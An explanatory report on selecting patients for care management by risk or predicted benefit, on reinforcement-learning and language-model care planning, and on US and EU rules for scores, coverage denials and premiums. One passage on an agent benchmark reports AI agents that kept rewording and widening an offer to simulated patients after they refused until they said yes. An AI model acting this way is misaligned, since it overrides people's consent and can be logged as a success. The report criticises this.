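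Sheth and colleagues compared the two ways of selecting among high-risk patients in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking them by risk, while the other began ranking them by predicted benefit. The predictions came from a causal forest, a set of decision trees built to find groups in which treated and untreated patients' outcomes differ most. Only 20.4% of the people in the top third of one ranking were also in the top third of the other. The benefit ranking favoured people with newer diagnoses, refused prescriptions or a recent loss of secure access to food.

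Clinics that ranked patients by likely benefit had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected. That would be a reduction of about half across all eligible patients, but care teams reached only 31% of them. By the study's estimate, the patients they reached had 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months. This averages about 64 across the whole group, so nearly a third of the improvement must have occurred among patients who never spoke to the team. Something other than the ranking probably differed between the clinics. Managers chose which clinics would switch based on the clinics' readiness, and four of the five authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. The result is a good reason to run a randomized trial, but not to expect that ranking patients by likely benefit would halve a health system's emergency visits.

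### When "unlikely to benefit" means "hard to reach"

A benefit score depends on whom a programme managed to help in the past. Joan, the shift worker without a car, may miss every call because the nurses phone while she is at work. If the programme counts her as enrolled, its data will show that people like her don't improve. If it counts only people it spoke to, she won't be in the data at all. A future score could then rank her low for likely benefit, even though nobody has tried calling her in the evening.

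A second analysis of the Camden trial, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), illustrates this concern. The researchers used facts recorded before randomization to predict who would take an active part in the programme, then compared the programme and control groups among the 20% most likely to do so. In this subgroup, 19.0% of the programme's patients returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of the controls. The difference at 180 days, the trial's main measure, was not statistically significant. The analysis suggests a benefit but doesn't establish one, partly because the subgroup had only 156 people and partly because the researchers, several of whom worked for the Coalition, chose this analysis after the original result was known.

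| | All participants | The 20% most likely to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Arrested in the past six months | 6.0% | 0% |
| Diagnosed with substance use | 32.6% | 25.6% |
| Without sufficient family support | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| Without a high school degree | 46.4% | 76.9% |
| Hispanic | 29.5% | 52.6% |

A programme that used this model to choose patients would enrol fewer people who were homeless, recently arrested or without family support. It would leave out many of the people the Coalition had designed the service for. It would not favour the privileged in every respect, since most of the patients most likely to participate had not finished high school.

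North Carolina's experience shows that a benefit score doesn't have to work this way. Among the high-scoring patients whom care managers interviewed, 21% lacked transport, 14% had unstable housing and 78% had at least one social difficulty or a mental illness. Unfilled prescriptions and avoidable emergency visits may have raised the scores of people with such problems. But the interviews covered only people whom a care manager had reached, so we can't tell from them who was missing. In Wisconsin, the score also used missed appointments and online portal use. Either could count for or against a patient, depending on how people with the same record had fared in the old programme.

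Dollar savings are a poor measure of benefit for someone who gets too little care, for the same reason that cost is a poor label for need. A care manager who arranged all the care Joan is missing might raise her yearly spending from $9,000 to $12,000, and an analyst using North Carolina's method would record a loss of $3,000. DuBard and Jackson acknowledge that better health or a better experience of care may be worth paying for even if it saves no money in the short term. A programme run on that principle has to train its score on an outcome other than savings.

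It is defensible to prefer patients who are likely to benefit, because giving a place to someone the programme can't help denies it to someone it could. But a patient's predicted benefit may be low either because no nurse could improve their condition or because the service doesn't suit their life, and claims data don't distinguish between the two. A health system can investigate by offering some low-scoring patients a service with evening calls, a loaned phone or help with housing, and measuring whether they improve.

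A programme with more eligible people than places could also fill some places by lottery, as the single-site veterans' trial did. Comparing winners with losers would measure benefit without confounding, and the losers would show what happens under usual care. Analysts could also use the losers' outcomes to keep the risk score accurate. If a programme lowers patients' risk from 20% to 12% and analysts retrain the score on the results, the new score will estimate similar patients' risk at 12%, and they may not be selected for a programme that would have helped them. To prevent this, Chislett and colleagues propose withholding risk scores from doctors for a random group of patients, who can still get the same treatments.

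Withholding useful information from a patient's doctor is ethically uncomfortable, and may be unacceptable if the patient could be seriously harmed. A lottery for scarce places is easier to defend, because some people would go without a place anyway. The lottery should include enough people who are homeless or hard to reach by phone to measure their results separately, because no score can be trained to predict whether a programme helps people who never get the chance to join it.

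## From a score to a care plan

Suppose the invented woman of 72, whose diabetes and heart failure give her a score of 1.033, has a place in a care management programme. The nurse who calls her still has to work out what to do and record it in a care plan, which sets out her problems and goals, the actions she and her clinicians have chosen, who will take them, and when someone will review them. *MedSWFlow* (2026), a method for drafting social workers' plans with a language model, divides the work into six stages. A risk score helps at most with the first, which is assessing the case. The others are analysing the problems, setting goals, planning actions, anticipating risks, and deciding how to judge the results.

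### Two plans for one score

Two very different women could have this record and this score. Call them Alice and Vera.

Alice lives with her husband, drives, and takes her tablets as prescribed. But two doctors have prescribed her blood-pressure drugs that have much the same effect, and she gets dizzy when she stands up. She also takes ibuprofen for a bad knee. Ibuprofen makes the body retain fluid and can worsen heart failure. She pays cash for it, so it doesn't appear in her insurance claims.

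Vera's prescriptions are fine, but her husband, who sorted her tablets and drove her to the clinic, died in March. Since then she has missed about half her doses and two appointments, and she struggles to wash and cook.

A nurse who visits both women on April 7 might agree on these plans with them. Alice most wants to walk to the park without fear of falling.

| Order | Problem | Goal | Action | Responsible | Review |
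|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ibuprofen may be worsening her heart failure | Less knee pain without it | Stop ibuprofen and choose a safer painkiller | Her doctor | April 10 |
| 2 | Fluid could build up while her drugs change | Catch it early | Weigh herself each morning and call if she gains 5 pounds in a week | Alice, with a nurse to take the call | April 14 |
| 3 | Dizziness, and two similar blood-pressure drugs | No dizziness on standing | Check every drug in the house, then decide which to stop | Pharmacist, then her doctor | April 17 |
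| 4 | High blood sugar | A target she and her doctor agree on | Adjust her diabetes drugs once the other changes have settled | Her doctor | May 12 |

Vera wants to stay in her own home and doesn't want a stranger there every day.

| Order | Problem | Goal | Action | Responsible | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed doses | Take her tablets every day | Pack the tablets by day and phone her each evening for two weeks | Pharmacist packs, her daughter phones | April 14 |
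| 2 | No way to reach the clinic | Keep her heart appointment on April 22 | Book a ride and confirm it with her the day before | Community health worker | April 23 |
| 3 | Trouble washing and cooking | Manage safely at home | Assess her at home and arrange an aide for two mornings a week, the most she will accept | Social worker | May 5 |
| 4 | High blood sugar | A target she and her doctor agree on | Test again after a month of regular doses, before changing any drug | Her doctor | May 12 |

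If the nurse swapped the plans, each woman would get help with problems she doesn't have. The order matters too, because a doctor who knew only that Vera's blood sugar was high might prescribe a stronger dose. Once she started taking all her tablets, that dose could push her blood sugar dangerously low.

Each action also involves smaller steps that somebody has to complete. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that act on patients' behalf, includes the case of a man in his 60s on Ohio Medicaid who wants a mobility scooter. The agent has to get his consent to contact his doctor, send the signed form, find a supplier that his plan accepts, and learn which documents it requires. It then has to arrange an in-person examination, make sure he knows the date, check that the paperwork reaches the plan, and confirm which device the examiner recommends, which may not be a scooter.

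### Why a list of drivers is not a plan

Software can list a score's main "drivers", the inputs that raised it most. Alice and Vera would get identical lists: age and sex, heart failure, diabetes, and the combination of the two diseases. Neither list would include ibuprofen or a husband's death.

A nurse can use a driver to choose an intervention only if it causes the outcome and somebody can change it. Age may contribute to illness, but nobody can change it. Home oxygen predicts high costs because the people who need it are very ill, and taking it away would remove the driver but harm the patient. Alice's ibuprofen is a likely cause, and she could stop taking it, but it isn't in the data.

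A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily have more useful drivers. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a compact summary of a patient's record can predict well and still leave out the facts that determine whether a treatment will help. Zhao also warns that a plausible explanation of a model's output is not evidence about causes.

Drivers can still prompt a nurse to ask questions, just as a doctor might ask questions if Joan, the shift worker without a car, didn't collect a prescription. A high impactability score would also prompt questions, because it suggests that the programme helps people like Vera but doesn't show which of its services she needs.

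### How a system that recommends actions works

Some systems recommend an action, such as phoning a patient or visiting her at home, rather than producing a numerical risk score. Developers often build them with reinforcement learning, which uses sequences of situations, actions and results to learn which action to prefer in each situation. In health care, developers usually train these systems on old records because trying out actions on patients could be dangerous.

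Waymark, the company that ran the benefit-ranking programme in Washington State, produced several of these systems in 2025. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used 2.77 million past decisions about 168,126 patients. For each decision, staff had taken one of nine kinds of action, such as calling the patient, visiting them or referring them to a specialised service. The records also showed whether an unplanned emergency visit or hospital stay followed.

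They first built a risk model that estimated the chance of such an event soon after each decision. It used very little information, mainly how far the patient's record had progressed and what had happened at the previous step. Given one decision that preceded an event and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the first about 81% of the time.

Next they set a threshold to screen out unsafe actions:

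*threshold = the level that predicted risk stays at or below in a share 1 − α of past decisions*

With α at 10%, the threshold was a predicted risk of 3.77%, and about 88% of all decisions fell below it. Finally, they used those decisions to fit a policy, a formula that gives each of the nine actions a probability based on the patient's situation.

Harmful events followed 1.82% of all decisions but only 1.15% of those below the threshold, which Basu and colleagues describe as a 37% reduction. The rate fell because the threshold excluded the riskier decisions from the count, not because any patient avoided a trip to hospital. By these figures, harmful events followed about 6.7% of the excluded decisions.

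The screening step also can't separate a safe action from an unsafe one, because the risk model uses facts about the patient but not the action under consideration. If Vera's predicted risk were 5%, the system would rule out a call, a visit and a ride. The patients at greatest risk would get no recommendation, which is acceptable only if a person takes over.

The policy seems to have learned little from past decisions. For comparison, the researchers trained another model to copy what staff had done, and it matched their choices about 11.1% of the time, as often as random guessing among nine actions would. They estimated that following the new policy would lead to results similar to those of the copying model.

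### The fairness variant and the later systems

A single threshold may screen out more decisions for one group of patients than for another. In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each group its own threshold. They tried two rules for setting them. One let through the same share of each group's decisions, and the other let through as many decisions as possible while keeping harm under a cap.

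The first rule worked as intended, passing between 87.5% and 88.1% of decisions for every racial group. The second rule passed more than 99% because its cap on harm was too loose to matter. The cap allowed a harm rate of about 3%, 2 percentage points above the rate under the single threshold, but harm followed fewer than 2% of all decisions.

Neither rule improved the estimated results for patients. The estimate under the first rule matched, to five decimal places, the estimate for copying past practice. The policy also barely distinguished between patients. Its largest published weight was 0.004, so a typical difference in age or history would change the odds of one action over another by less than 1%.

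The two papers did find differences between racial groups. In the table below, zero means no harmful events, and a lower number means more or worse ones.

| Group | Past results, first paper | Estimated results, fairness variant |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| White | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Asian | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| Hispanic | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Other | −0.22 | −0.21 |

The columns come from different samples and methods, so the higher numbers on the right don't show an improvement. The first column describes what happened after staff made their own decisions. It can't show whether the groups differed in health, the help they received or their readiness to use a hospital. Men had slightly worse results than women (−0.195 against −0.184), but the researchers counted patients of unknown sex as men. Equal thresholds give groups an equal chance of a recommendation but don't guarantee equal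 benefit.

A third system corrects the flaw in the screening step. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the risk of each action separately and compared each patient with similar past cases. They then ranked the actions that passed the screen:

*value of an action = expected result − penalty for uncertainty − penalty for risk − penalty for staff time*

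The researchers estimate that this system would avoid nearly all the harmful events and cut staff effort from 17.1 units under the copying model to 0.05. It's hard to believe that choosing better between texts, calls and visits could prevent almost every emergency visit with almost no staff time. An error in the estimate seems more likely. The paper has no useful results by race or sex because the researchers removed most of that information to protect privacy.

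The fourth system comes closest to a care plan. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington. The system's nine actions include help with transport, food, housing, mental health and substance use, as well as watchful waiting. It could recommend a ride for Vera, but it picks only one action at a time and doesn't name who should act or set a review date. In a simulation, 46% of patients had an emergency visit or hospital stay if staff followed its advice, compared with 58% under usual practice. The uncertainty range for the difference is 2 to 22 percentage points.

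All the researchers on these four papers work for Waymark, and all the results are retrospective. None of the papers tested the recommendations on patients.

### What past decisions cannot teach

Zhao arranges the evidence for such systems on a ladder with six rungs:

1. The researchers have defined the decision and its goals sensibly.
2. The records can support a fair comparison between actions.
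3. The new policy has better estimated results than current practice.
4. Those results survive changes in the assumptions and hold for different groups.
5. The system helps patients in a prospective study, with real staff using it.
6. The benefit lasts after launch.

The Waymark papers report estimates and some checks by group, which belong on the third and fourth rungs. But each rung depends on those below it, and the second is weak here.

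One reason is that records can't show the effect of an action staff seldom took. Zhao notes that even millions of records can hold almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare situation. The fourth system recommended substance-use support in 26% of cases, while staff had chosen it in fewer than 0.1%. The recommendation may be right, since 20% of the patients had a substance use disorder. Reviewers who read 200 cases of disagreement also concluded that the system often detected substance use behind anxiety or depression. But the records contain almost no examples of what happened when staff offered that support.

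Staff also make decisions for reasons they don't write down. Suppose coordinators phone 100 people. The 80 who sound well get only the call, and 8 of them later go into hospital. The 20 who sound confused also get a visit, and 6 of them go into hospital, when 8 would have done so without the visit. The records show admissions for 10% of the people who were only phoned and 30% of those who were visited, but they don't show who sounded confused. Software trained on these records will recommend calls over visits, even though the visits prevented two admissions.

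Basu and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of error by repeating their estimate with a second method, which gave a reduction of 11.2 percentage points, close to the original 12. They concluded that unrecorded differences were unlikely to have distorted the result much. That conclusion is too confident, because both methods relied on the same records. Zhao warns that agreement between methods doesn't justify the assumptions they share.

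Patients' preferences are missing as well. All four systems treat emergency visits and hospital stays as the main thing to avoid, but Vera wants to stay in her own home and has refused daily help. A developer could add a penalty for ignoring her wishes, but the software might still recommend daily help if it lowered her risk of admission enough. For this reason, Zhao argues that developers should not represent strict clinical limits only as large penalties. The software should likewise rule out any action the patient has refused.

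The last missing piece is a prospective test, which Basu and colleagues themselves call "the decisive next step". Zhao recommends testing in stages, starting with a silent trial in which the system makes recommendations that nobody sees. A programme could then randomise each low-risk choice, such as a text or a call, and compare the results. It would also have to record when staff overrule the system, because patients' care depends on the decisions of both.

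### Care plans drafted by language models

Language models can read a patient's notes and write a whole care plan, with several problems and actions in order. In a small pilot reported in *Can AI write my care plans?*, Oras, Puis and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 draft plans for 11 patients from their discharge summaries, health records, prescriptions and a full needs assessment. The patients' own care managers rated the drafts and found them useful but not reliable.

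| Question | Care managers' ratings of the 11 plans |
|---|---|
| Were the listed diagnoses relevant? | 8 relevant or mostly relevant, 3 with outdated or misplaced entries |
| Was the plan safe? | 9 safe or minimally risky |
| Did it add anything? | 4 added something useful, 5 added little, 2 had wrong or confusing details |

One draft included a diagnosis that belonged to the patient's spouse. Others left out current drugs, listed duplicates or didn't show that a treatment had stopped. In two cases, the care managers thought the drug errors could put the patient at risk if left uncorrected. With only 11 patients, the true rate of errors this serious could be from about 2% to 52%. The care managers liked the drafts' clear structure, and some thought the drafts covered patients' social and emotional circumstances better than expected.

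Safety ratings were much higher in a larger study. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 to write nursing plans for 120 women who had recently given birth. Three experts rated the plans without knowing which model had written them. ChatGPT's plans averaged 5.00 out of 5 for safety but only 4.07 for how well they fitted the individual woman. The cases were easier than Alice's or Vera's because the researchers left out records with major gaps or contradictions. The pilot's drafts went wrong on problems of this kind, such as old diagnoses and conflicting drug lists.

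Models can also explain medical information well. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), raters gave a model's answers to questions about blood-sugar readings an average of 4.37 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for clinicians' answers. Major safety concerns appeared in 0.7% of ratings for each. But performance depends on the subject. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, even the best model gave clinically unacceptable answers to more than one question in five.

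Models have had more trouble doing a care manager's whole job. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could review a chart, contact a simulated patient, carry out assessments and write a plan. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 32% of these tasks on a single try and only 8% on all three tries. An agent that used GPT-5.5 completed 1.3%. These models date from spring 2026, so newer ones may do better. The test is also strict, since one failed check fails the whole task.

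The most worrying failures concerned consent. In 337 of the care-management attempts (about 15%), the patient first refused, and the agent kept rewording and widening the offer until the patient said yes. A programme that counted only enrolments would record these as successes. Chen and colleagues rightly conclude that completing the task is not a sufficient measure of safety.

Better plans may not lead to better health, at least in the short term. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians in one group had a language model check their notes during visits. According to epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), the checks improved their notes and treatment decisions. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians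 had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tool used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and two weeks is too short to judge a plan for heart failure or diabetes.

On this evidence, a language model can summarise a long record, arrange the plan, suggest standard goals and warning signs, and explain them in plain words. For Alice, it might well notice the two similar blood-pressure drugs. A pharmacist or doctor would still have to check the list against the bottles in her house and decide what to stop, and would need enough time and authority to reject the draft. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* studied health workers at two Nigerian clinics who wrote their own plans before seeing a model's comments. After seeing the comments, they changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, so the model's advice needs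 to be good.

Cohere Health's *Helping care managers spend time guiding care, not processing paperwork* advertises software that prepares a care plan "before your team picks up the phone". That could save a nurse an hour of reading. But a plan drafted from Vera's claims would probably cover diet, blood sugar and heart failure, and leave out her need for a ride. The nurse would have to talk to Vera to learn about the ride and the two mornings of help she is willing to accept. Sheth and colleagues describe care teams that build each plan around goals the patient has named, so a draft made before the first call should leave the goals blank.

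## Rules on permitted use and responsibility

An insurer could use the same score to forecast a woman's costs, to decide whether a nurse should call her, or to set her premium, and different laws would apply to these uses. American and European rules mostly depend on what an organisation does with a score, and they vary in whom they bind and what they require a person to do.

| Use | Rule | Who is bound | What a person must do | Status |
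|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients | US anti-discrimination rule (45 CFR 92.210) | Hospitals, practices, insurers and others with federal health funding | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | In force |
| Choosing patients | US health-IT disclosure rule | Developers of certified medical-record software | Nothing, though users can read the disclosures | In force in August 2026, with removal proposed |
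| Choosing patients | US medical-device law | Software makers | Be able to check the reasoning, if the software is exempt as decision support | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| Choosing patients | NCQA accreditation | Health plans that seek it | Check the selection method for racial bias | Voluntary |
| Deciding coverage | Medicare Advantage rules | Private Medicare plans | Consider the individual's circumstances | In force |
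| Deciding coverage | California's SB 1120 | Health insurers under state regulation | Have a qualified clinician decide medical necessity | In force since January 2025 |
| Setting premiums | Affordable Care Act | Insurers selling individual and small-group cover | Nothing, because insurers may not price on health | In force since 2014 |
| Setting premiums | EU AI Act | Makers and users of AI that assesses risk or sets prices in health insurance | Oversee the system, with training and authority | Duties first set for August 2026, with a delay proposed |
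| Automated decisions generally | EU data-protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | Organisations handling personal data under EU law | Usually, offer human review on request | In force since 2018 |

### Choosing patients for extra care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. That covers nearly every American hospital and health insurer. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tools, automated or not, that these organisations use to support clinical decisions. The text in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) has three parts:

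- An organisation must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. None of them requires a clinician to review individual cases.

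The definition doesn't mention care management, but it almost certainly covers a score that selects patients for it. In its explanation of the rule, the HHS Office for Civil Rights includes tools for screening, risk assessment and eligibility, whether an organisation applies them to one patient or to a group. One footnote gives the example of algorithms that predict future health needs from past spending and therefore under-represent Black patients, the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019. The office excludes billing, automated coding and similar work when it is unrelated to clinical decisions. A health system that uses a score only for its budget is therefore probably outside the rule, but the rule applies once the system uses the same score to decide which patients a nurse calls.

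The score in the 2019 study did not use race, but the duty to identify tools should still cover it because it used age. Nearly every risk score uses age and sex, so a health system should have nearly all of them on its list. The duty to reduce discrimination then applies to each listed tool, and the text doesn't limit it to the characteristic that led to the listing. On this reading, a hospital that lists a score because it uses age must also consider whether it is biased by race. A hospital's lawyer could argue for a narrower reading, since HHS does not require organisations to identify every tool that measures race indirectly, but the general ban would still apply.

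"Reasonable efforts" has no precise definition. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, a hospital need not obtain the developer's training data. But if it knows or should know that a tool could discriminate, it should question the developer or consult public sources such as medical journals, news reports and professional associations. The office considers an organisation's size and resources, so it would expect more of a large hospital group than of a rural clinic. After the publicity about the 2019 study, a large health system that selects patients by predicted cost would struggle to claim that it did not know of the risk. It could show reasonable efforts by checking whether patients from different groups with equal scores are equally ill, and changing the label if they are not. HHS has set no limit on how much bias may remain.

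Patients may never learn that a score affected them. HHS declined to require organisations to notify patients, because organisations change their tools often and notices cost money. It did call disclosure good practice.

Two changes in 2026 affected the rule. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) stated that a court had struck down parts of the 2024 regulation on gender identity and that the rest remained in force. In July, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, intentionally or not.

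LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out that the July change is limited to Title VI, so the rule on decision support tools still stands. But for race, Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its prohibition and its enforcement, and label bias usually arises without anybody intending it. HHS therefore seems less likely to pursue a hospital over a score like the one in the 2019 study. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. (In 2019, by contrast, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth that discriminatory results were unlawful whatever the intent.)

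The July change may also affect how a health system corrects a score. LeadingAge reports that HHS removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. Adding points to Black patients' scores now looks legally riskier than retraining the score to predict illness, which doesn't require race as an input.

### Disclosure, device law and accreditation

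A hospital can't judge whether it is misusing a score unless it knows what the score is for. Since the end of 2024, developers of certified medical-record software have had to disclose details of the predictive tools they supply with it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the required details, including the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of its training and test data. An honest developer of a typical cost score might write that the score forecasts spending for groups and should not be used to judge how much care a patient needs. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

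This rule would help most where a hospital buys a score as part of its record system. It doesn't cover an insurer that computes scores itself and sends practices a list of patients, which is how many care management programmes begin.

The federal health-IT office, ONC, wants to drop the requirement for these disclosures, known as "model cards". *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes removing 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, and one of the revisions would end the model-card requirement. ONC still listed this as a proposal in late August 2026. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change would take effect with the final rule, as would the removal of a separate criterion for handling care plans.

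According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office justifies the change by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels. Probably few doctors read model cards, but a card can be useful even if its only reader is the analyst who decides whether to buy the tool.

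The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks few of these scores. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for the administrative support of health facilities from the definition of a medical device. Its examples include population health management and "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness", which describes a typical risk score. Congress therefore treated these scores as administrative, while HHS's civil rights office treats them as clinical when they affect who gets care. A vendor may be right that its score isn't a medical device even if no one at the FDA has checked whether the score measures need.

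Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician needs a different exemption, which has four legal conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the FDA's January 2026 guidance on these conditions, which replaced the 2022 version.

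Under the new guidance, the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends only one diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental shift. The change could matter for the systems that recommend actions or draft care plans, but only if a clinician can see why the software chose an action.

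The most direct requirement to test a selection method comes from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private body that accredits American health plans. Its population health standards have required plans to assess whether the way they sort members into groups is racially biased. Accreditation is voluntary, though many states require it for plans that serve people on Medicaid. NCQA revises its standards every year, so a plan should check the current edition. A plan should also choose carefully what to test, because the score in the 2019 study would have passed a check that compared predicted with actual costs.

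### Deciding whether to pay for care

An insurer's refusal to pay for treatment is a financial decision and doesn't forbid the treatment. But for anyone who can't afford the treatment, the refusal has much the same effect as a medical decision to withhold it.

Suppose Alice and Vera, the two women with the same score, each break a hip and go to a nursing home to recover. Software compares their records with those of past patients and predicts that both will stay 17 days. On day 17 Alice can go home, where her husband will help her on the stairs. Vera lives alone and can't yet get to the toilet by herself. If her insurer stops paying that day, she must pay several hundred dollars a day herself, appeal, or go home before it is safe. A prediction that is right on average can still be a poor reason to end her stay.

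Medicare Advantage rules address this problem. In 2023, CMS told plans that they must decide medical necessity "based on the circumstances of the specific individual" (quoted by the HHS Office for Civil Rights) and not with software that ignores those circumstances. Under CMS guidance from 2024, a plan may use a predicted length of stay to assist a decision but may not end coverage on that basis alone. Before a plan issues a denial on medical grounds, a doctor or another professional with suitable expertise must review it. Vera's plan would therefore have to find out how she is managing on day 17.

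California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is stricter about who decides. An insurer may use AI when it reviews requests for treatment, but the software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely only on data about groups. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation.

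Other states have passed similar laws. Texas bars automated systems from making any part of a denial decision, Maryland's law resembles California's, and Nebraska prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Arizona requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on medical grounds. These laws leave large gaps. States generally can't regulate coverage decisions by Medicare Advantage plans or by employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so SB 1120 would not help Vera even if she lived in Los Angeles.

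These laws also don't set a minimum time for a review. The HHS Office for Civil Rights cites a 2023 ProPublica investigation that reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims without reading them. A doctor who signs a batch of refusals may satisfy a rule about who must decide, but is unlikely to satisfy one that requires her to consider each patient's history. A regulator could find out whether doctors are considering each case by asking how long reviewers spend on it and how often they depart from the software.

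### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The main American test case on these issues is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients' families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the tool came from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth's Optum division. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare used the tool to override doctors and wrongly deny care to its Medicare Advantage members.

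UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded and says its medical directors make the decisions, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company also describes the tool as "a guide". The same article cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

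If that goal applied to each patient, the defence would be hard to believe. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a clinician could not give someone like Vera another week without missing the goal. If it applied to the average over hundreds of patients, a clinician could extend one stay and shorten another, but she would still be under pressure to make the average match. The case may depend on internal documents that show which it was.

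The complaint also alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, because patients won about nine in ten appeals. Those appeals show that many denials were wrong, but they don't establish the error rate for all denials, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest.

The claims that survived concern what UnitedHealthcare promised its members more than the accuracy of its algorithm. Hilton (2025) reports in *Minnesota judge* that in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed the claims of negligence and unfair insurance practices but let a claim for breach of contract proceed. Federal Medicare law displaced most of the state-law claims. But the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealthcare's own plan documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians" and did not mention AI. The judge treated this as a matter of "basic contract principles",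 according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. An insurer that tells its members that doctors make its coverage decisions may therefore have to prove that they do, even where no law on AI requires such proof.

On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs requested. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* takes the order as a sign that courts may require insurers to disclose how AI coverage tools work.

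By August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a "filed-rate" defence. Broadly, this doctrine stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. At a hearing on September 1, the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming expert witnesses to October 14, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The ruling did not address whether UnitedHealth had misused the tool.

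### Setting premiums and payments

American law is simplest for premiums, because it limits what an insurer may use to set them instead of requiring a person to review the result. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers selling individual and small-group policies may vary premiums only by age, location, tobacco use and the number of people covered. They may charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as the youngest, but they may not charge a woman more because she has heart failure. Medicare Advantage plans can't set a member's premium by her health either, though they may receive more money for her through risk adjustment.

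The protection is weaker for people with insurance through work. An employer can't charge a sick employee more than her colleagues, but an insurer can raise the price for a whole large employer whose workers cost more. Employers that pay medical bills themselves often buy "stop-loss" insurance against very large claims. A commenter told the HHS Office for Civil Rights that stop-loss insurers single out group members with high medical needs. The office replied that these policies cover the employer, not individuals, and that the anti-discrimination rule applies only if the insurance discriminates against individuals on a protected ground. A small firm may therefore face a much higher price because of one very ill worker, even though the law protects her own premium. Short-term health policies and life insurance also fall outside the Affordable Care Act's pricing limits.

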